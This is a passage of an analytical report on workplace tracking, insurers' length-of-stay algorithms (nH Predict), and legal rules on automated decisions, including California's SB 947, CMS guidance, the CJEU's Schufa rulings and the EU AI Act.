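To dismiss an employee on grounds other than dishonesty, UPS must confirm the tracking data "by direct observation or other corroborating evidence", which is close to a corroboration rule. Only the sole-basis rule applies to lesser penalties, and even that is unclear. The opening sentence bars any discipline based solely on tracking data. A later sentence bars a warning notice on that basis unless the employee has already had a verbal counselling session about an identical infraction, which implies that UPS may issue one after such a session. The two sentences were consistent when the opening one covered only discharge. UPS could now argue that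 the specific sentence prevails over the general one.

The bigger gap is the exception for dishonesty, which the contract defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. In its summary, the union says the clause prevents any discipline "based solely on technology" but doesn't mention the exception (Teamsters, 2023). Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a dissident group within the union, had criticised similar highlights of an earlier contract. In *Technology & Discipline*, TDU wrote that UPS alleged dishonesty in the vast majority of dismissals based on technology. Some of the dismissed drivers had recorded an attempted delivery for a package they had missed, or recorded a home as a closed business. TDU said that managers sometimes encouraged such shortcuts, and that the dismissals had repeatedly survived challenge.

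TDU campaigns against UPS and the union's mainstream leadership and gives no count of cases, but the incentive it describes is real. If one label lets an employer dismiss someone without corroboration, managers will tend to use that label. The 2023 text narrows the exception by providing that failing to remember accurately what the technology shows is not in itself dishonesty. Without that provision, a manager could ask a driver where he was at 2:10 p.m. three weeks ago and treat a wrong answer as a lie.

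The rules on cameras and sensors have caused disputes too. The World Socialist Web Site reports that UPS defended a two-sensor Lytx device by saying that the inward-facing camera does not "record" the driver. But the clause requires UPS to disable monitoring as well as recording. The union can settle whether monitoring is off by demanding evidence of what the company has disabled. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* passes on members' reports that managers were calling drivers into the office over sensor alerts, although the contract bars the use of those alerts at any stage of discipline. A driver may not know whether such a meeting counts as coaching or as the start of a disciplinary case.

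### What happened when an employer broke its promise

A worker enforces a clause like this by filing a grievance. At UPS, panels with equal numbers of company and union representatives hear disputes over the national contract, and unresolved cases can go to binding arbitration. The arbitrator must then offer a hearing date within six months.

An arbitration award against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, shows how strictly an arbitrator may enforce an employer's promise about data. In 2015 PG&E and its electrical workers' union agreed that the company did not intend to use a GPS system called Telogis for discipline, except in cases of recklessness, a pattern of carelessness or non-compliance, or intentional violations that put people at risk. In 2018 managers suspected staff at the Napa yard of padding their overtime, and investigators checked timecards against Telogis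 records. PG&E dismissed five workers in 2019, including a foreman with 29 years' service.

A PG&E report accused a foreman of misconduct on at least 22 dates. An earlier arbitrator had held that the company could not use Telogis to discipline anyone, so it pursued 13 charges that it hoped would stand without Telogis. In *Decision and Award*, Hirsch (2023) upheld only three. Hirsch rejected eight because the report had drawn on Telogis for those dates, and two because supervisors had enforced the overtime rule inconsistently.

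Hirsch would not let PG&E remove the GPS readings from its case and argue from the remaining evidence. On 14 January 2018, the foreman's timecard claimed a missed meal, but his expense form showed he had eaten one. Hirsch disregarded the form because the GPS data might have first drawn investigators to that day. His approach was stricter than a corroboration rule, which would have accepted the form as independent evidence. American criminal courts similarly exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search.

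The surviving charges concerned two unreported meals and 4.75 hours of double-time pay that the foreman couldn't properly explain. Hirsch thought they were too minor to justify dismissal and ordered PG&E to reinstate the foreman, but without back pay. By then the foreman had been out of his job for more than four years.

The UPS clause might have produced a different result. Padding a timecard is dishonest, so the employer could have relied on the GPS data alone if the employer proved an intent to defraud. Proving intent might have been difficult, since PG&E's own security department had concluded that the foreman did not intend to misrepresent his travel time and was following what seemed to be common practice at the yard.

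The award also mentions that PG&E may now use Telogis data for discipline, so the protection didn't last. The company and the union have since agreed to try newer tools. IBEW Local 1245's *Letter Agreement LA R1-21-58-PGE* (2022) covers a pilot of Nauto in-cab cameras for driving safety. In a letter about another pilot (IBEW Local 1245, 2022), PG&E promised not to use the technology's information for discipline until the pilot ended, when the two sides would discuss the question. Waiting lets both sides learn how accurate a tool is, but it also means the employer will already have the equipment running when the union negotiates over discipline.

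### The employer's case

Some of the charges that Hirsch dismissed may well have been true. He acknowledged that without the 2015 agreement the foreman would have been in far more serious trouble. An employer can reasonably object to a rule that makes it ignore good evidence, especially when the conduct is dangerous. One New York park ranger received a disciplinary memo for allegedly driving at 75 miles an hour in a 45 zone, which could also endanger people outside the vehicle.

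Corroboration is also hard to get when an employee works alone. If no supervisor was in the van, the tracker data may be the only evidence, and a strict corroboration rule would then prevent any discipline. A speed reading is probably more reliable than a supervisor's memory, and a recording can clear a driver wrongly blamed for a crash.

New York City argued similarly before its labour board. According to the NYC Office of Collective Bargaining's *DC 37, 15 OCB2d 11 (BCB 2022)* (2022), the city claimed an overwhelming interest in using the data to protect employees and the public, and denied that the technology created a new basis for discipline. The board ordered it to bargain with the union. A duty to bargain does not determine what the two sides will agree, although the union's newspaper said in its headline that the city could not use the data against its workers.

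In March 2026 the City of New York issued a matrix of penalties that refers to that bargaining. It allows discipline "triggered solely by a telematics alert", which a sole-basis rule would forbid. In exchange, drivers get a scale of penalties set in advance and a definition of each violation. Speeding counts only if it lasts ten seconds or more, which should exclude some drivers who speed up briefly to let an ambulance past. An agency can go outside the matrix if it learns of an infraction independently and uses the tracker only to verify it.

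This seems a sensible compromise for speed, which a tracker measures directly. It would suit AI cameras less well, because whether a driver was distracted is a matter of judgement. A fixed penalty for each alert would punish drivers for the software's mistakes as well as their own.

### California's law

Workers without a union have no such contract. California's legislature tried to protect them in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required human review of disciplinary and dismissal decisions made by automated tools. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to notification duties covering "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on the use of customer ratings.

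Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstates the law by summarising it as a ban on "relying on AI to decide to fire someone".

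The law covers software that issues a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation, and excludes databases and datasets. A call score or a "distracted driving" alert would probably count, but a plain GPS log or a call transcript might not. If not, an employer could dismiss someone over a GPS log without the law applying, and such logs were the only evidence in many of the disputes over vehicle tracking.

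The statute's term "corroborate" is also weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use the same data "that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS is the law's abbreviation for an automated decision system). An earlier version of the bill required an independent human investigation, according to *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment.

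How much this matters depends on the tool. A manager who watches the clip behind an alert can see whether the driver was holding a phone, and one who listens to a call can hear whether the agent was rude. These are real checks, even though the evidence isn't independent. A manager reviewing a weekly driver score may have only the alerts that went into it, and adding them up again will give the same score.

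An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in a separate written notice and describe the employee's own data on request. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law never defines "primarily relies". An employer that decides it relied on the system only partly will send no notice, and the employee may never learn there was a score to challenge. If a case reaches a court or the Labor Commissioner and someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

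Perhaps few cases will get that far. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is small compared with the cost of losing a job, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. National Law Review expects some employees to try using a Californian statute that lets them enforce the labour code on the state's behalf instead.

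Employers' representatives thought even this version was unnecessary. BSA, a software industry group, complained in August 2026 that the bill would add "yet another framework" to California's existing and proposed rules on automated decisions. Those rules include privacy regulations that Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 7. Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and New York City also restrict the use of automated tools in important employment decisions, according to National Law Review.

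From January 2027, a second Californian law, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer a person's emotional state. This could affect call-scoring software that judges whether an agent sounded irritated. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes a safety exception whose scope is still unclear. A driving camera is more likely to qualify than a call-centre program.

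A union can give up SB 947's protections through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the law, sets the terms of work and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't specify how strong that protection must be, so a union might accept weaker rules in return for higher pay. The UPS contract predates the law and can't have waived it. Unless the parties add a waiver, a UPS driver in California will be entitled to a human check that the contract doesn't require if the company dismisses the driver for dishonesty after July 2027 primarily because of an automated score or alert.

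## Predicted length of stay and the end of Medicare-funded care

An employer can also judge its staff against predictions about other people. naviHealth manages nursing-home care for American health insurers. Journalists obtained documents showing that it gave staff targets based on how long an algorithm, nH Predict, expected patients to stay. The company described the algorithm as a guide. The dispute is over whether its predictions came to determine when insurers stopped paying.

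### How a plan stops paying

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicare Advantage lets members get this insurance through a private plan. The government pays the plan a set amount per member, so the plan keeps more money when it spends less on care.

After a serious illness or injury, a member may need rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Medicare covers up to 100 days, but only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, such as at home. Coverage depends on what the individual patient needs now, and an average for similar patients isn't enough to determine that.

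UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure at naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. Once a patient is in the facility, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, schedules reviews of the case. At each review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who alone can refuse coverage. The facility then gives the patient a notice that coverage is ending, but the patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing.

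An appeal goes first to an independent review organisation, which can be asked to reconsider its decision, then to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. A patient who loses coverage during treatment has to pay for further care or go without it.

About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth. The coordinators can't deny care, but they choose which cases the physicians see.

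### What nH Predict estimates

nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients. Its database covers about six million people, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter critical of insurers. The tool estimates how much function the patient is likely to regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of going back to hospital. It also estimates how many days they will stay and where they will go next.

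A coordinator who uses these estimates to predict that a patient will go home in two weeks can arrange home care and order safety equipment before the patient leaves. UnitedHealth says the tool is meant for such planning, and that its medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the prediction. When members sued in 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

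Coordinators also use the prediction to help choose review dates, although UnitedHealth says they make the final choice using their clinical judgement. Suppose a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days stops meeting the criteria on day 16. A review that day could end coverage almost at once, while a review on day 22 would leave the plan paying for several more days. An early review also gives the plan an earlier chance to stop paying by mistake. Although a review isn't a denial, its timing can affect when coverage ends, so the prediction can too, even if the medical director never sees it.

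### From a guide to a target

STAT, an American health news outlet, investigated naviHealth in 2023. The AI Incident Database records that, according to documents STAT obtained, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Staff who didn't comply faced dismissal, according to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards page for STAT's series. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

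Such tight targets leave almost no room for clinical judgement. STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Three per cent of that is about 12 hours, and 1 per cent is about 4 hours. A patient who misses a few days of therapy because of an infection would exceed either limit.

The 1 per cent figure was an overall target, so a short stay could in principle offset a long one. But if a coordinator has ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, the predicted total is 200 days. A 3 per cent target allows 206 days and a 1 per cent target allows 202. If one patient falls ill and needs 30 days, the other nine must leave a combined four days early to meet the 3 per cent target, or eight days early to meet the 1 per cent target, even though nothing about them has changed.

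Even a tool that is right on average would cause this problem. Suppose patients need 20 days on average, as predicted, with a standard deviation of 10 days. For a coordinator with 25 patients, the average stay would then have a standard deviation of 2 days (10 ÷ √25). If the averages follow a normal distribution, a coordinator who gave every patient the right care would still exceed the 3 per cent limit about 38 per cent of the time and the 1 per cent limit about 46 per cent of the time. Across many thousands of patients these differences would largely cancel out, so the company could reasonably use the same comparison to check its forecasts, but using it to judge coordinators with small caseloads penalises them for bad luck.

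The target also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays near the predicted date, the predictions will match the recorded lengths of stay.

This differs from automation bias, because a coordinator may be sure the prediction is wrong but follow it to keep their job, so training staff to be more sceptical of software wouldn't help. The physicians were supposed to be a check on the coordinators, but they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

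Walter's records show that two days before she received her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client and declined to answer STAT's questions. The director may also have had better evidence, so the records don't prove that the estimate decided the case, but they are hard to reconcile with UnitedHealth's account of how naviHealth's physicians work.

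An insurer has a legitimate reason to watch the length of stays, because some patients stay longer than they need to and a facility paid by the day has little reason to send them home. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that Medicare's regulator considers reviews of this kind important for reducing inappropriate care. But a company could set a target for how promptly coordinators complete reviews, or check a sample of their decisions against the medical records, without rewarding coordinators for matching a forecast.

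### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Between 2019 and 2022 all three refused prior authorisation, meaning approval before care begins, far more often for post-acute care than for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). Post-acute care follows a serious illness or injury and is provided in nursing homes and other settings.

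UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), writing on behalf of patients suing the company, cite these figures in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* as evidence of what happened after the insurer began using nH Predict in July 2019. Axios (2024) reports that the subcommittee found the insurer's denial rates rose each year as it automated its processes.

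The timing suggests a link between nH Predict and the increase, but doesn't show that the tool caused it. The subcommittee counted refusals to let care begin, whereas a predicted length of stay matters most for when care ends. Its work also covered rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict when it made naviHealth responsible for reviewing cases, so reviewers and procedures changed along with the software. The subcommittee discussed other software too, including a model for authorising care automatically. The pandemic also changed who needed post-acute care during these years.

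According to UnitedHealth's own filing, coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023. This implies that they did before then, so a connection is possible. To isolate the tool's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar patients whose reviewers followed the same procedures, some using the tool and others not.

The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes a peer-reviewed study that found nH Predict reduced post-acute coverage by 13 per cent, mainly through its effect on longer nursing-home stays. That reduction could have come from ending unnecessary care, necessary care or both.

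Denials of requests for nursing-facility care continued to rise at Humana, which also used naviHealth, from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 13.5 per cent by June 2024, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, which draws on two inspector general reports. In 2026 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked Humana how long patients had stayed before it sent them notices ending coverage, and how often it sent another notice after a patient won an appeal. They sent similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS. The answers would reveal more about the end of care than these denial rates for prior authorisation do.

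### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and disciplined employees who didn't follow the tool's recommendations. Other plaintiffs report that their coverage ended after about 8 to 14 days.

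Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed five of the suit's seven claims, including those based on state insurance laws, because federal Medicare law overrides state rules on the same subject. Tunheim let the members pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

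None of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Tunheim waived the requirement because the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealthcare sent new denials after patients won appeals and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. At this stage he had to assume that the allegations were true.

Under the ruling, members may be able to enforce a statement about who makes decisions, much as the arbitrator enforced PG&E's promise about its GPS data. But what counts as a physician's decision remains a difficult question. UnitedHealth can point to the physician who issued each denial, so the members will have to show that this physician was mostly approving a result that the software and the staff targets had already produced.

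In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more evidence. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents about:

- nH Predict's design goals, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- performance measures and pay for the staff who make post-acute recommendations, going back to November 2017
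- reviews of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board

UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The court sensibly disagreed, since a coordinator's referral puts a patient at risk of denial. The court did not require the company to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool. That may matter less than it seems, because the members' case depends on how the company used the predictions.

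The order gives the documents to the plaintiffs, not the public, so the public evidence about the targets still comes mainly from STAT. UnitedHealth also published its own audit in November 2026. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the audit found minor problems in how the insurer develops its medical policies but didn't evaluate how staff apply them. The audit therefore can't rule out that the insurer presses staff to stop paying too early, even if its written criteria are sound.

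The members say they overpaid premiums because they did not get the review process they were promised, and they want damages. By August 2026 UnitedHealth was seeking to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company raised this defence too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

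### What reversed denials can show

The lawsuit alleges that more than 90 per cent of denials based on nH Predict are reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would reveal very little about the other 9,980 denials. The alleged reversal rate therefore doesn't establish the "90 per cent error rate" reported in some headlines.

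Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it received new records, or because paying costs less than continuing to argue.

Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same limitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals. More than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed at least 9.6 per cent of all refusals (0.12 × 0.80). These requests cover every kind of care, and most had nothing to do with nH Predict.

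Federal investigators who looked more closely at nursing facilities found that about 95 per cent of appealed refusals ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth had processed. The small difference is weak evidence that naviHealth was worse than other reviewers. The high overall rate is more worrying, because each successful appeal means that someone entitled to care had to wait for it. But we can't tell from the figures whether software, a hurried physician or missing paperwork caused the original refusal.

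### What Medicare and California allow an algorithm to do

In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans. For coverage from January 2024, plans must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is necessary. They must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these fully settle the question. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds.

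CMS applied these rules to algorithms in a February 2024 memo to insurers, using an example very close to nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Before sending the notice, the plan must reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. Using software to decide coverage from a large dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances does not comply.

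The reassessment makes this more like a corroboration rule than the sole-basis rule that the word "alone" suggests, because the plan needs current evidence about the patient. The rule's weakness is that the same people collect and interpret that evidence. A coordinator with a 1 per cent target can reassess a patient on time and give more weight to the one therapy note that suggests the patient is ready to leave. The memo doesn't address staff targets.

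California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, gives software a narrower role in decisions by state-regulated health plans and insurers. A tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The tool must take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on data about a group. An insurer could argue that nH Predict meets this last requirement because it uses the patient's own details to find similar people.

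SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped Lokken or the other plaintiffs even if they had all lived in California. Tunheim dismissed their state insurance law claims because Medicare already regulates how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions, and the same reasoning seems to apply to SB 1120. The law is more useful to Californians with other kinds of private insurance.

Both sets of rules let software approve requests or select which ones need a closer look. UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, whose company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that such statements from insurers are technically true but points out that the software selects which cases "enter the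 denial risk pathway". If it approves the easy cases, physicians see only those it has already marked as doubtful. California's ban on software that delays care might cover some of this sorting, depending on how regulators interpret it.

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare has required few prior authorisations, but in January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of them in six states. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. The model doesn't cover nursing-home stays. Software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria.

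This rule keeps the software's output advisory only if clinicians have the time and freedom to disagree with it. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a lawsuit alleging that a system at Cigna, another insurer, let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. A doctor working at that speed would satisfy a requirement that a human make each denial, but couldn't read the patient's records.

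WISeR also gives the companies a financial reason to refuse requests, because CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance. The companies employ or contract the clinicians who review the software's output, so a company could recreate naviHealth's problem by giving those clinicians savings targets.

Early results give critics some grounds for concern. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which summarises an advocacy group's report, says that one contractor in Washington State approved only 47 per cent of the requests it decided by 30 March. The group also reports backlogs and patients waiting in pain. If the contractor followed the rule, a clinician made every refusal, but the approval rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong or how long clinicians spent on each.

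## Credit scores and the European rule on automated decisions

UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth belong to the same corporate group, so neither can easily blame the other when a patient's coverage ends. In lending, the company that calculates the credit score is usually separate from the one that refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled on a case in which the scoring company said it had not made any decision.

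### The Schufa case

SCHUFA Holding, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as those others did. Medicare doesn't let a plan end care based only on this kind of reasoning, but European law has no general ban on it.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, whose loan application failed after Schufa sent the lender negative information about her. She asked Schufa for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection regulator rejected her complaint.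 She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. There are three exceptions:

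- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long worried lawyers. On a narrow reading, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a nominal human reviewer, and the article would not cover Schufa either, because Schufa itself had not refused anyone credit.

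The CJEU rejected that reading. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating a score, and nobody disputed that Schufa's calculation was automated. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". When a score plays a "determining role", calculating it is itself an automated decision. The general test is whether the recipient "draws strongly" on the score.

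The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If it had ruled that only the bank made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from Schufa, and the bank generally would not have had it.

Credit scoring can still be lawful under the ruling, but Schufa needs one of the exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to check whether a German statute on scoring provides one. Those judges had serious doubts, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

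### What remains of the advisory defence

After Schufa, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by calling its output advice or pointing to a person at the end of the process. The Court applied the word "solely" to the automated processing that produced the score, before any bank employee saw it, so the employee's later involvement no longer affects whether that test is met. Whether Article 22 applies now depends on how much the employee's decision relies on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in lending decisions but almost always followed the score. The ruling closes much of the loophole that Green found in rules against solely automated decisions.

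The Court set no percentage for strong reliance, but some facts would clearly point to it. The lender's software might reject applications below a cut-off score before anyone opens them. Staff might need a manager's permission to approve a low scorer but not to refuse one. They might have little information about the applicant besides the score, or only a minute or two to read what they have.

The refusal rate for low scorers matters too, but a high rate doesn't prove that loan officers rely on the score, because the refusals and the low scores may both result from the same unpaid debts. Testing for reliance means comparing officers' decisions when the score changes and the other facts don't. This is easier with unusual records, such as those for Allegheny County's child-welfare score.

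An applicant sees only her own refusal, so she will rarely have any of this evidence. The agency may not have it either, even though its legal position depends on it. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and as information at another. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to write limits into its contracts and ask its customers for their refusal rates. Turnitin's warning to universities gives the company no comparable reason to find out how they use its scores.

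The Schufa judgment leaves some doubt about scores that a bank calculates itself. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that there would otherwise have been a gap in the applicant's protection, because one company had the information and another made the loan decision. That argument is weaker when a bank uses its own model, since the bank does both. The bank could still be making a solely automated decision if its staff only confirm the model's recommendations, but a claimant would have to prove this without much help from the judgment.

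The right to human intervention also has a practical problem. If the agency has made the decision, the person who intervenes may be an agency employee, who can correct a wrong entry or recalculate the score but can't grant the loan. The applicant would then have to go back to the lender, which might not reconsider.

### What a refused applicant can learn

Schufa had refused to disclose its factors and weights, and the 2023 ruling didn't settle how much information an applicant can demand. The CJEU took up that question next, in a case about a mobile phone contract in Austria, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

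The operator refused the customer, called CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court held in a final decision that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved in the check. CK then had trouble enforcing that decision, and another Austrian court asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

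In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general leaflet on how credit scoring works would therefore not be enough for CK, who needed to know why a person with her record had failed the assessment.

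The agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. A page of formulas would be useless to most applicants, and the Court considered it an inadequate explanation. The Court suggested that an agency might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant who learns that she would have passed without two unpaid bills from March can check whether she paid them, which she couldn't do if she were told only that "payment history" counts for 35 per cent of the score.

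Companies can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse outright to explain a decision. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This protects genuine secrets, but an applicant for a €10 phone contract may give up before the authority or court decides.

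### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how an output is used in practice, whereas the EU's AI Act starts from the provider's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. A vendor that prints "for guidance only" in the manual but advertises instant loan decisions has therefore specified both uses, and can't rely on the manual alone.

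A system's purpose determines which duties apply. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). For credit, the list covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness or producing their credit score, but not detecting financial fraud.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

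- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment of a kind that Annex III covers

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these things. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, health, economic situation, performance at work or similar characteristics. The CJEU had already accepted that Schufa's scoring is profiling, so a credit agency can't get the exemption by calling its score preparatory.

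Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Before selling the system, they must document their reasoning, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. Since a 2026 amendment, the public entry no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks the system is exempt, so a journalist or applicant who doubts the exemption has less information for judging the claim.

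Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months. The organisation must also tell people when it uses a system from the Annex III list to make or help make decisions about them.

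These articles require more than a nominal reviewer, but neither one sets a test of whether reviewers do catch the system's mistakes.

### A document checker that starts judging applicants

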